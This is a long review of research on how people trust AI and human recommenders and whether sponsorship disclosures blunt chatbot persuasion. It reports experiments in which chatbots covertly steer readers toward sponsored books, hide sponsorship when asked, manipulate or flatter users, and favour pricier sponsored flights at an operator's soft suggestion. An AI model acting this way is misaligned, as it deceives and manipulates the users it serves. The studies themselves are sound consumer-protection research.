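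Kapitan and Silvera review interviews that support the same conclusion. Most interviewees assumed that celebrities endorse products for money, but treated this as a normal part of show business. Other research found that people rated a brand more highly when its endorser worked for no other brand. This makes sense, because someone who endorses many brands gives little sign of preferring any of them. A chatbot that recommends products in every category, from vacuum cleaners to shoes, is in roughly the same position, although each user sees only a few of its recommendations.

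The identity of the speaker doesn't always matter. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, gave participants either two or six arguments from a likable or unlikable communicator. Participants who expected to discuss the topic later were more persuaded by six arguments, whether or not the communicator was likable. Those who didn't expect to discuss it were more persuaded by the likable communicator, regardless of the number of arguments. Sternthal, Dholakia and Leavitt (1978), in *The persuasive effects of source credibility*, found that a highly credible source was sometimes less persuasive than a less credible one, and that the hearer's initial opinion played an important part. So a chatbot's name may influence someone casually asking about vacuum cleaners more than a buyer who has been worrying about a decision for weeks.

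### A speaker with no motive

Rozenberg Quarterly says that people who have nothing to gain seem more trustworthy, which suggests that a speaker with no motives should do well. But the criminal who argued for stronger law enforcement was persuasive because he had an apparent motive to say the opposite. A chatbot with no stake in vacuum cleaners has no such motive, so its recommendation doesn't gain credibility this way.

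A 1968 experiment by Koeske and Crano, which Wood summarises, suggests that having no apparent motive may help a speaker only a little. It compared a speaker who said what the audience expected with one about whom the audience had no expectations. The predictable speaker seemed slightly less credible but was equally persuasive.

Kelley's theory also shows how buyers could misjudge an AI's recommendation. A buyer who rules out reporting bias because an AI has no reason to lie may overlook knowledge bias from the text it learned from, or a sponsor's hidden instruction. The buyer may then see no pressure or personal bias behind the AI's choice of A and conclude that A is better.

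Mazzù, Andria and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Humans vs. AI Recommendation on Consumer Reactions*, cite research in which people saw an algorithm that discriminated as less motivated by prejudice than a human who did, and felt less moral outrage as a result. This doesn't mean they find an algorithm's advice more credible.

### AI against human experts in a shop

Much recent work starts from a 2022 paper by Chiara Longoni and Luca Cian. They found that people tend to prefer AI recommendations for practical products and human ones for products bought for pleasure, apparently because they think a machine can assess a detergent but not a chocolate. Longoni and Cian called this the "word-of-machine" effect. According to Mazzù and colleagues, the effect disappeared when Longoni and Cian described the recommender as a human and an AI working together.

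Mazzù and colleagues used a slightly different distinction, between search products, which buyers can judge from information available before purchase, and experience products, which buyers must use to judge. After asking 80 people to sort ten products into these categories, they chose a laptop and a virtual reality headset. Participants imagined shopping online and saw a product page that listed specifications and said that either "cutting-edge" AI or industry experts had recommended the product. They then rated how transparent and credible the source seemed and whether they would follow the recommendation.

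The researchers ran three versions of the experiment. In the second, they replaced the ordinary experts with a "Super Expert", a highly experienced and reputable person. In the third, they added a recommendation from the Super Expert and AI combined.

| Recommenders compared | Participants | Laptop | Headset |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and industry experts | 485 | AI did better | No clear difference |
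| AI and a Super Expert | 247 | No clear difference | Super Expert did better |
| AI, a Super Expert, and both combined | 293 | The combination did worse than either alone | No clear difference |

The differences in the first experiment were small. Averaged over both products, participants' intention to follow the recommendation was 4.44 out of 7 for AI and 4.19 for the experts, a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation. The paper reports p-values of 0.008 and 0.009 for its main comparisons. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were really none. The test statistics printed beside them imply p-values between about 0.03 and 0.05, so the evidence is weaker than the reported p-values suggest.

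The role of credibility is less clear than the paper's summary suggests. Mazzù and colleagues conclude that people found AI more credible for laptops because it seemed more transparent. AI scored higher on transparency for the laptop (4.83 against 4.30), but averaged over both products, participants rated the experts more credible (4.91 against 4.72). The statistical model links transparency to credibility and credibility to intention, but it uses ratings that each participant gave in one sitting, so it can't show that transparency caused credibility. Participants also learned nothing about how the AI worked, so "transparent" describes their impression of it.

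Two more shopping experiments found a larger disadvantage for AI. In the first experiment in *Psychological Ownership as a Boundary Condition in AI Recommendation* (2026), which had a final sample of 710, people rated an AI recommender 0.94 points less credible than a human one on a seven-point scale. The gap was 0.69 points when participants had first named the AI. Lower credibility explained essentially all of people's lower willingness to follow the AI, with little sign of a separate dislike of machines.

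In the second experiment, some of the 766 participants also described the AI's appearance, personality and conversational style. They found it more credible than a standard AI, unless they already felt strongly that the AI was "theirs". The paper suggests that this feeling of ownership can remove or reverse the AI's disadvantage. But the experiment didn't measure ownership towards the human recommender, so its analysis of ownership compares one AI with another.

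The naming result may also be somewhat inflated. The researchers removed the fastest tenth of people in the naming task and those who typed meaningless names. The other groups had no naming task, so the same check could not remove their careless participants. The people left in the naming group may have been more attentive or enthusiastic to begin with.

Even taken at face value, the result should worry the buyer. Naming a chatbot after the dog doesn't improve its knowledge of vacuum cleaners. If "my pick is A" had a likelihood ratio of 4 before the naming, it still does afterwards, but the buyer may be more inclined to act on it.

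### Health advice from a nurse, an "AI nurse" and ChatGPT

Health advice has higher stakes, and here a larger experiment favoured the human. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, report a study of 1,502 American adults in July 2025. They preregistered it, publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data. Each participant read three conversations in which a fictional patient asked for advice about lowering cholesterol, chest discomfort and freezing eggs. The adviser was the same in all three conversations, and was either a licensed nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT.

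For the cholesterol and chest conversations, participants rated the advice's credibility at 3.53 out of 5 when it came from the nurse, 3.13 from the AI nurse and 3.21 from ChatGPT. The two AI scores were not reliably different, so calling the AI a nurse does not seem to have made its advice more credible. Participants were also somewhat more likely to say that the patient should follow the nurse's advice, but the gap was smaller, with 3.36 on a four-point scale for the nurse, 3.20 for the AI nurse and 3.22 for ChatGPT.

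Whether the advice matched common sense mattered about as much as who gave it. Some participants read intuitive advice, such as going to the emergency room for chest discomfort, and rated it 3.46. Others read accurate but surprising advice, such as treating acid reflux because the patient's circumstances made a heart attack unlikely, and rated it 3.12. The gap was 0.48 points for chest discomfort and 0.20 for cholesterol, so people discounted correct advice most in the conversation where a mistake could be most serious. A buyer with the same tendency would find a chatbot that recommends a famous brand more credible than one that correctly recommends an obscure machine.

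Landrum and colleagues expected people to see AI as less politically biased than the human nurse, particularly on egg freezing, for which they wrote neutral, conservative-leaning and liberal-leaning versions of the advice, but they found no such difference. Participants also rated the AI sources lower on benevolence, a measure that included how unbiased and trustworthy the source seemed, so an AI's lack of personal motives did not give it an advantage here. The AI nurse scored 4.76 out of 7 and the human nurse 5.39.

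The gap in competence was just as wide, at 4.82 for the AI nurse and 5.60 for the human. *Psychological Ownership as a Boundary Condition in AI Recommendation* argues that people doubt an AI's trustworthiness more than its expertise, but its experiments combined the two into one score. When Landrum and colleagues measured them separately, people doubted both.

In Landrum and colleagues' study, participants who were more sceptical of medicine tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent and the human nurse as less benevolent, though the correlations were weak (0.18 and −0.13). The study measured scepticism by asking, for instance, whether participants thought they understood their own health better than most doctors do. The researchers suggest that AI may appeal to sceptics because it does not visibly belong to the medical profession. If so, people who suspect doctors' motives may trust a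 machine more because they think it has none, although sceptics did not favour ChatGPT in the same way.

### Why the results differ

The results seem to depend a good deal on which human the AI is compared with. Mazzù and colleagues describe a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, that found people tended to resist algorithms when the human alternative was highly competent, such as a doctor, and to prefer them when it was vague, such as "other participants". Mazzù and colleagues' own results fit this pattern, because AI lost its advantage for laptops when it was compared with a Super Expert instead of experts. Landrum and colleagues compared AI with a licensed nurse, so it isn't surprising that people found the nurse more credible.

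Suspicion about motives might also contribute. An online shop's experts presumably work for the shop, so a buyer might wonder whether they recommend the most profitable products, whereas a nurse answering through a patient portal has no obvious reason to steer a patient away from eggs. But suspicion can't be the whole explanation, since people in the psychological ownership experiments strongly preferred a human recommender who was also helping them shop.

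The kind of product matters too, but there is little evidence about which product characteristics matter. Mazzù and colleagues used one search product and one experience product, so their results might reflect some other difference between laptops and headsets, such as laptops being more familiar. A vacuum cleaner doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the buyer can compare suction figures beforehand but has to use it to find out how awkward it is on the stairs.

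Findings on humans and AI working together are the hardest to reconcile. Longoni and Cian found that adding a human removed people's reluctance to use AI, while Mazzù and colleagues found that combining the two made a laptop recommendation less attractive. Mazzù and colleagues suspect that participants were confused about who had contributed what. That is plausible because people who read "AI and an expert recommend this" cannot tell whether the expert checked the AI's choice or approved it without checking. Testing this explanation would require telling some participants exactly how the expert and the AI divided the work.

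The measures also differ, and none of these AI experiments measured an actual purchase or medical decision. People rated credibility and said what they would do, or what a fictional patient should do. Stated intentions can show whether a label changes how people see the same advice, but they are weaker evidence of what people would actually buy or do about a symptom.

The experiments also can't establish whether people trust the right source. Landrum and colleagues gave participants the same advice under different names, and Mazzù and colleagues did the same with product descriptions. This is a good way to isolate the effect of a name, but it doesn't test how reliable the sources really are. A participant who trusts the nurse more may be sensible, since outside the experiment nurses have training and can lose their licence. Whether a gap of 0.4 points is too large or too small depends on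 how often nurses and chatbots are right about similar questions, which credibility ratings don't measure.

### AI influencers

An AI influencer is a computer-generated character that promotes products on social media, often with a face, a name and a personality. Unlike a text chatbot, it can be rated on all three parts of Ohanian's scale, including attractiveness.

Michigan State University's *Why consumers connect with AI influencers* describes research by Zheran Liu, Juan Mundel and Patricia Huddleston, who measured people's immediate responses to a product endorsement from an AI-generated influencer. Although participants knew she was AI-generated, many responded to her as they might to a person in how much they liked her, trusted her or felt that she understood them. Researchers call this one-sided sense of connection with a media figure parasocial interaction. People who felt it more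 strongly were more willing to accept the influencer and said they were more likely to buy the product.

This is an association, so people who already liked the product may have warmed to the influencer. But it suggests that people can respond socially to a speaker they know is artificial. Similarly, people credited paid celebrities with liking a product despite knowing about the fee. That inference is sometimes correct, because a paid celebrity might really like the product, but an AI influencer's enjoyment of her face cream is only part of the script.

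In experiments with real brands, both human and AI influencers could increase people's engagement with a brand, but a good fit between influencer and brand strengthened the effect only when the influencer was human. People may take a human influencer's fit with a brand as a sign of experience that an AI influencer lacks. For example, a human runner who promotes running shoes has presumably used them.

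Mundel recommends that brands use storytelling to make AI influencers credible, because a new AI influencer has no history by which people can judge its recommendations. Huddleston warns that people may see an AI influencer that seems too human as an attempt to trick them. A human influencer's past is useful to buyers because it includes products the influencer has tried and advice that turned out well or badly. An invented past could make an AI influencer's recommendation more persuasive, but the influencer would have made the same recommendation whatever past the brand had written.

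## Experiments on sponsored AI advice and its disclosure

A buyer who trusts a chatbot because a machine has no reason to lie may forget that the company running it could have one. The usual remedy in advertising is to disclose that someone paid for a message so that people can adjust for it. Researchers have been testing whether this works when the message comes from a chatbot. Maier and colleagues note that Google extended advertising to its AI Overviews on desktop in May 2025 and that OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. OpenAI says it keeps advertisements out of the answers, so experiments that put the promotion inside the answer test something more intrusive than what OpenAI describes.

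### The persuasion knowledge model

Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed the persuasion knowledge model in 1994. Persuasion knowledge is people's awareness that someone is trying to persuade them, and how. A shopper who knows that "only two left in stock" is a sales tactic interprets it differently from one who takes it as information about the stock. The model predicts that people will look more critically at a message, and usually discount it, once they recognize that it is meant to persuade them.

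A disclosure should therefore matter most when it reveals a purpose that people did not already know about, a condition that *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) takes from research on sponsored Facebook posts. On this view, telling the vacuum cleaner buyer that "my pick is A" came from an AI would do little good, since the buyer typed the question into a chatbot. Telling the buyer that A's maker pays for the recommendation should help much more. How far the buyer should then discount the recommendation depends on how often the payment decides the answer, which disclosures rarely mention.

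### Choosing a book with a sponsored chatbot

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 American eBook readers to choose a book, which they expected to receive afterwards. The catalogue held 5,495 Kindle titles from two lists of the best books of the 2010s and 2020s, so there were few really bad choices. A program secretly labelled as sponsored a random fifth of the books each person saw, so sponsorship did not indicate a book's quality or whether it suited the reader.

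Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. Others talked to a chatbot that showed five books at a time, with the sponsored one first and neutral descriptions of all five. The rest talked to a chatbot instructed to steer them strongly towards the sponsored book. The researchers warned some of these participants beforehand that the chatbot would promote certain products, and labelled those products "Sponsored". For others, they told the chatbot to be subtle so that nobody would notice. Each chatbot ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the choice of model made no clear difference.

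| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Kept the book over $1 | Change in keeping after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | 33.1% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 3.6% | 30.3% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot that persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% | 37.6% | −5.2 points |
| Chatbot that persuades, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | 38.7% | −5.0 points |
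| Chatbot that persuades subtly | 40.7% | 9.5% | 38.2% | −5.2 points |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot had little effect by itself, and the 4.4-point difference between the first two rows could easily be chance. The share of people who chose a sponsored book more than doubled when the chatbot was instructed to persuade them, and even the subtle version produced a much higher share than placement alone.

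The researchers also compared how the chatbots described sponsored and unsponsored books. Superlatives and emotional language were 96 percentage points more common for the sponsored books, and claims that a book matched the reader's tastes were 65 points more common. Outright false claims were rare. The chatbots also attached caveats to the other books and gave them perfunctory descriptions. Readers were most likely to choose the sponsored book when the chatbot did this often. Superlatives did not predict the choice, perhaps because almost every conversation contained them. Since the models chose their tactics in response to each reader, these patterns can't prove which tactic worked. But a vacuum cleaner buyer who watches only for excessive praise of A might overlook a sentence such as "B is a solid option, though some people find it heavy".

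### Who noticed the promotion

After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias, and those who had then picked out the books they thought the system favoured. The detection score in the table is the average share of those picks that were sponsored, with zero for anyone who noticed no bias. Only 22.3% of people who talked to the persuasive chatbot without labels reported bias, but those who did identified the promoted books with about 80% accuracy, so the difficulty was mostly in suspecting bias at all. With the subtle chatbot, 14.6% reported bias, close to the roughly 11% who did when the system only put sponsored books first.

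When the researchers added the warning and labels, 39.9% reported bias. The other 60% may still have noticed the labels. The question was about bias, and people who had read the warning may have seen a labelled promotion as ordinary advertising. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people noticed the labels but didn't take them into account when judging the chatbot's advice.

People also miss advertising outside chatbots. *Detecting Generated Native Ads in Conversational Search* (2024) cites earlier research in which most users failed to recognise native advertising, which imitates the material around it, and could not reliably tell paid search results from unpaid ones.

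### Keeping the book or taking the dollar

The researchers then offered each participant a dollar instead of the book. In each version, between 30% and 39% kept the book, and the differences were small enough to be chance. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots created genuine conviction, since people kept the books they had been steered towards about as often as those they had chosen more freely.

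That conclusion seems too strong. The average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, and most people in every version gave theirs up for a dollar, so few can have valued it highly. A sales pitch can also convince a reader who would have been happier with a different book. Asking people a month later whether they had enjoyed what they read would be more informative.

The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose again. The share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points in all three persuasive versions. The drop was larger as a proportion of those who had first kept their book. With the unlabeled persuasive chatbot, 26 of roughly 150 such people, about one in six, now took the dollar. The drop was just as large among people who had seen the labels, so they apparently learned something from the debriefing that they had not learned from the labels.

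### What the "Sponsored" label changed

With the warning and labels, 55.5% of people chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% without them. Each version had about 400 people, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of 12.6 points to a rise of 1.1. The warning and labels may have helped somewhat, but they did not remove the chatbot's influence. Sponsorship was random, so readers who fully allowed for it would have chosen a sponsored book only about 20% of the time.

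The comparison has another weakness. The researchers tested the labelled version in February 2026, about two weeks after the unlabelled one, and gave the chatbots different instructions. They told the earlier chatbots never to mention sponsorship and the later ones to disclose it whenever they discussed a sponsored book. The later chatbots occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality, which would have worked against the label.

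Ignoring the label may also have been reasonable in this task. All five books roughly matched the reader's request and came from lists of favourites, so the sponsored one was seldom a bad choice. Buying the wrong vacuum cleaner would be a more serious mistake than choosing the wrong book.

### Advertisements inside ordinary answers

People who expect some salesmanship from a shopping assistant may not expect it from a chatbot that is helping them write a cover letter. For *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that looked like ChatGPT and had 179 people use it for tasks such as planning meals and writing stories. For two-thirds of them, the system identified the conversation's topic, guessed the user's interests, picked a relevant product and instructed the model to work it into the answer. Half of these people also saw a small blue "Sponsored" link at the bottom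 right of each answer that contained an advertisement.

Between two-thirds and seven-eighths of the people in the advertising groups noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant said, "I felt like it was just giving suggestions". About half of those shown the "Sponsored" link did not notice it, and only three or four people clicked it.

Participants rated answers with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than answers without any. The highest ratings came from people using GPT-4o, the better of the two models in the experiment. But in a separate test, another model acting as judge gave answers with advertisements lower marks in every category. Each group had only about 30 people, so the ratings are tentative, but they suggest that product placement can make an answer seem more useful without improving it.

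Labelled advertisements made people trust the chatbot less and find it more intrusive. Rather than click the link, several participants asked the chatbot why it had mentioned a product, or told it to stop. Asking is natural in a conversation, but the operator's instructions can limit how truthful the answer is. Salvi and colleagues, for example, instructed the chatbots in their two unlabelled persuasive versions not to reveal that any books were sponsored, so a suspicious reader who asked might not have got a truthful answer.

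### Showing people the chatbot's instructions

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested a much fuller disclosure on 1,500 British adults in July 2026, a week before the EU began to require chatbot providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI. Each participant rated a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot for two to six rounds, and rated it again. Everyone talked to the same chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra with instructions to win support for the policy using facts and evidence, without revealing this goal.

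One group saw no disclosure. A second saw a card that labelled the conversation as AI-generated, and a banner with the same message during the chat. For a third group, the card also stated "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion" and disclosed the position the chatbot would argue for, the text of its instructions, and that it had been told to hide its purpose. Their banner also said that the chatbot was trying to change their opinion.

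Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points with no disclosure, by 13.1 points with the AI label and by 6.3 points with the full disclosure. The results rule out an effect of the AI label larger than about two points in either direction. People had noticed the label, since 97.8% of that group remembered it. But 98% of the group without a label also knew that they had been talking to an AI, and 29.5% of them remembered a label they had not been shown.

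The full disclosure worked much as the persuasion knowledge model predicts. People who saw it scored 0.71 points higher on a seven-point scale of awareness that the chatbot had tried to influence them, and they argued against it more in their heads. In the chat, 15.5% disagreed at least once, compared with about 7% in the other groups. The disclosure also made people think worse of the campaign behind the chatbot, but it did not make them noticeably angrier or lead them to leave the conversation sooner.

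The design can't establish which part of the disclosure made the difference. It might have been the chatbot's purpose, the description of its methods, or its instructions to conceal that purpose, which may seem especially underhand. Everyone also knew that the conversation was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. People who expect neutral help from a chatbot would learn more from the same card, so it might affect them more. But people might stop paying attention to such cards after seeing dozens of them.

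If the chatbot's facts were true and relevant, people who discounted them may have ended up less well informed, so a smaller change of opinion isn't automatically a better outcome. But there is some reason to doubt the chatbot's accuracy. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, who wrote its instructions for an earlier British study, found that 62% of GPT-4o's claims were accurate under such instructions, compared with 78% under others.

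### Warnings about manipulation and flattery

Some disclosures describe a chatbot's conduct as it happens. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 Americans ask a chatbot for advice on a topic they felt unsure about. The chatbot secretly pursued a harmful aim, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. After its third reply, half the participants saw a notice that it might be manipulative, and from then on a small tag marked each reply that used a manipulative tactic. They could click to see the tactic, the words that carried it and the hidden aim it might serve. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's aim than those of participants without the notices.

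The system based its notices on the chatbot's own plan for each reply, which no ordinary buyer would have. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately with each other, and a language model hardly agreed with them at all. *Detecting Generated Native Ads in Conversational Search* explores a more modest kind of protection, an ad blocker that uses language models to find advertisements in generated answers. A paid mention of vacuum cleaner A is probably easier to find than a subtle appeal to someone's fears.

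A more general warning was much less effective. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A banner saying that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect on any measure. Another banner, warning that it might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", made people trust the chatbot slightly less and see it as slightly less objective. But it did not reliably change how far they thought they were in the right, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

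The warning may still have a small benefit. The results are compatible with it weakening people's belief that they were right by up to a fifth of a standard deviation, but not by the quarter that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's full disclosure achieved for policy attitudes. The two studies also covered different subjects, and people may find it harder to discount praise of themselves than arguments about a policy.

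### Why the disclosures had different effects

| What people learned | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot is an AI | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Opinions moved as much as without a label |
| The chatbot is an AI | Ibrahim and colleagues | No detectable change |
| The chatbot may flatter you | Ibrahim and colleagues | Less trust, but no reliable change in people's view of their own conduct |
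| The chatbot promotes some products, and these are the ones | Salvi and colleagues | Sponsored choices fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, possibly by chance |
| The chatbot's purpose and instructions | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Opinions moved about half as much |
| The chatbot's tactics and hidden aims, during the conversation | Smith and colleagues | Beliefs moved 78% less |

We can compare the "Sponsored" label with the disclosure of instructions by the share of the chatbot's influence that each removed. Instructing the chatbot to persuade raised the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 34.4 percentage points over placement alone. The label reduced that increase by 5.7 points, or about a sixth, and plausibly by as much as 12.6 points, a little over a third. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure removed about half of the chatbot's effect on opinions, and plausibly between a third and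 three-quarters. The ranges barely overlap, so the two disclosures probably differed in strength, but the experiments also differed in several other ways.

The disclosures revealed different things. A reader who sees a "Sponsored" label learns that someone has an interest in one book, but not that the chatbot has been instructed to make this book sound much better than the other four. Salvi and colleagues' participants learned beforehand that the chatbot would promote some products, but they did not see its instructions, and nothing warned them that the lukewarm descriptions of the other books were part of the promotion. This explanation also fits the strong effect of Smith and colleagues' notices, which pointed to particular words.

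The tasks differed as well. People who discount an argument about a policy can fall back on the opinion they already had, whereas someone choosing a book may have no earlier favourite. A reader who discounts the chatbot's praise of the sponsored book still knows little about the other four, which have dull descriptions. Similarly, when the vacuum cleaner buyer learns that A's maker paid for the recommendation, the buyer has a reason to doubt the praise of A but has learned nothing good about B.

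The outcome measure also matters, because a choice between products can miss a change that a scale from 0 to 100 would detect. Suppose the chatbot's praise puts the sponsored book 20 points ahead of its nearest rival in a reader's estimation. A disclosure that halves this lead to 10 points has worked as well as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's, but the reader still chooses the sponsored book.

People who have just read that a chatbot is trying to change their opinion may not like to admit on a scale, a few minutes later, that it succeeded. Some of the halving could therefore be a change in what people reported rather than in what they thought. The same problem affects Smith and colleagues' result, but it affects the book experiment less, because people there made a choice that they expected to have consequences.

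### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Researchers could separate these explanations by running both tasks together, over the same weeks. Participants would talk with a persuasive chatbot, either to choose a book or to discuss a policy. They would see no disclosure, a short label, a one-sentence statement of the chatbot's purpose, or its full instructions. Within each task, the chatbot would have the same instructions whatever participants saw. Those choosing a book would rate all five books from 0 to 100 after reading neutral descriptions and again after the conversation.

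If showing the instructions roughly halved the chatbot's effect in both tasks while the label did little in either, the main explanation would be what the disclosure tells people. If the instructions worked for policies but not for books, the task would matter more. If the instructions lowered readers' ratings of the sponsored book but people still chose it, the "Sponsored" label might seem to fail largely because choices were measured. Asking people again a month later would help show whether they had only been reluctant to admit that they had changed their minds.

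To have an 80% chance of detecting a label effect of 5.7 points, the experiment would need nearly 1,200 people in each group, about three times as many as Salvi and colleagues had. About 100 per group would give the same chance of detecting a fall of 20 points.

It would also help to make the sponsored book a poor match for the reader's request in some sessions and the best match in others. The existing experiments measure how far a disclosure reduces a chatbot's influence, but not whether it helps people choose the better product. A disclosure that made people reject everything labelled "Sponsored" would look successful on these measures, even if the sponsored product was the best one for them.

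## Tests of how accurate AI recommendations are and what sways them

A disclosure can prompt people to discount a chatbot's advice, but how much they should discount it depends on how good the advice is and how easily someone can influence it. To study this, researchers ask models questions with known answers. They also change a detail that should make no difference to the user, such as which airline pays a commission, and check whether the recommendation changes.

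### Checkable answers and matters of judgement

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems from specialists across theoretical physics. The answers are easy to verify and hard to guess, and a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working alone with web search and the ability to write programs, solved 49 of the problems at an average cost of under three dollars each. The researchers initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but after consulting the experts again they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions and concluded that the model had been right.

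A physicist therefore has strong reason to believe GPT-6 Astra's answer to a problem of this kind, though the test was small. The researchers ran it once, and the model's score of 49 out of 50 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 90% to nearly 100%. On the same problems, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 and GLM 5.3 solved 21. On a problem about a four-dimensional black-string spacetime, Gemini and GLM used formulas from a relevant paper that were valid only in five dimensions, and a reader who couldn't do the calculation could not easily have noticed the error.

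Models do far worse at judging which of two ideas is better. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals, and ten AI safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. The test has 92 pairs of proposals in which one strongly confident researcher scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Other researchers' scores implied the same preference 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the preference 60% of the time, narrowly better than guessing. No other model was clearly better than guessing, and the lowest score was about 41%.

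A source that picks the better of two options 60% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the same as the vacuum cleaner adviser whose answers a sponsor sets half the time. The human figure of 77% corresponds to a ratio of about 3.3.

When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of the two proposals in a pair, models changed the probability they gave to their preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had inspired it, despite instructions not to. Removing that question raised accuracy by 17 points, but the researchers could test this on only 18 pairs. The vacuum cleaner buyer can check for the order effect by asking "A or B?" and then, in a new conversation, "B or A?"

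The physics test and the proposal test also differ in what counts as a right answer. Nobody has carried out the 135 proposals to see which would have succeeded, so a model that disagrees with the researchers isn't necessarily wrong. The researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before the discussions and 68% afterwards, even when one of them was strongly confident. A reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that people had only about ten minutes per proposal, and that Fable 5 used very little computation and could not search the web. This objection has some merit, because Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when Baig and colleagues let it reason for longer. But it was the only model to improve with more reasoning in both formats they tried.

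Similarly, Chandra and colleagues noticed that when they asked AI agents to propose new physics problems, the agents dwelt on details that physicists would find uninteresting. They describe this as an impression from experience and did not measure it.

A vacuum cleaner recommendation combines measurable claims with judgments about what suits the buyer. Suction can be measured, so a model that finds and reads the test reports should get "A has the strongest suction" right. "A suits a small flat and a long-haired dog better than B" requires weighing noise against suction for a person the model knows little about. A model's record on measurable questions is not good evidence that it makes such judgments well.

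### A soft instruction to favour sponsors

A model that can pick the better product may still be given a reason to recommend another. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, asked 23 models to act as the assistant on a flight-booking site. The system prompt named some airlines that paid the site a commission and suggested, but did not require, that the model favour them. The model then had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored one cost almost twice as much. The researchers chose the sponsors at random for each trial, so an existing preference for a famous airline could not explain the results.

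Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 70% for Qwen-3 Next, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, models recommended it to 64.1% of users whose requests suggested they were well off and 48.6% of users who seemed poorer. Richer travellers can more easily afford the expensive ticket, but they gain nothing from paying more. A shopper who mentions being a surgeon may therefore get different advice about vacuum cleaners from one whose job suggests a lower income.

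Wu and colleagues also varied the size of the commission and the user's wealth, and fitted a formula to the models' choices:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α − β × (extra cost ÷ user's wealth) + γ × commission

Here α is the model's basic tendency to recommend the sponsored flight, β is how much it responds to the user's interests, and γ is how much it responds to the company's. Most models responded to the user's wealth, but they responded less consistently to the commission. Maier and colleagues repeated this part with GPT-3.5 Turbo and found that raising the commission from 1% to 20% of the fare changed the recommendation rate by at most seven points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by about 80.

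A human salesperson on commission should behave differently. In Chung and Harbaugh's game, the expert misleads customers more as the gap between the commissions grows. The models received no money, and the amount the company would earn barely affected most of them, but a sentence in the system prompt was enough to make them favour the sponsor. Having nothing at stake may even remove one check on misleading customers, because a salesperson might not lie for a tiny commission.

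When users had just enough money for the cheaper flight, the models still recommended the unaffordable one 21.4% of the time on average. When Wu and colleagues instructed the models to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often, frequently above 90% of the time. An operator therefore can't assume that a model will put the customer first when its system prompt tells it to.

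Maier and colleagues reproduced the main finding with ten mostly newer open models, whose average rate was 46.9%, and with two of the original OpenAI models. Researchers often use another AI model as a judge to classify thousands of replies, and the results can depend heavily on that judge. An early version of the replication put the sponsored rate at 4.7% because the judge ran out of room before reaching a verdict. After the team fixed this, three judges classified 47%, 65% and 71% of the same 1,000 replies as recommending the sponsored flight. We can be fairly confident that many models comply with a soft request to favour a sponsor, but small differences between the reported percentages mean little.

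### Grice's maxims and misleading omissions

A recommendation can mislead without containing a false sentence, so Wu and colleagues needed a broader standard for good behaviour than not lying. They used Paul Grice's account of conversation as a joint activity in which people can expect each other to follow four maxims. Quality means not saying what you believe to be false or lack evidence for. Quantity means giving as much information as the other person needs and no more. Relevance means sticking to the point, and manner means being clear and brief.

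The maxims matter because hearers rely on them to draw conclusions. If a friend recommends machine A for 400 dollars and mentions no other, the buyer will probably conclude that the friend knows of nothing equally good for 200. If the friend does know of one, they have broken the maxim of quantity without saying anything false. Wu and colleagues listed seven situations in which a company's interest might conflict with the user's, and identified the maxims that a model would break by siding with the company. For example, recommending a worse flight breaks relevance, and leaving out who paid breaks quantity and manner.

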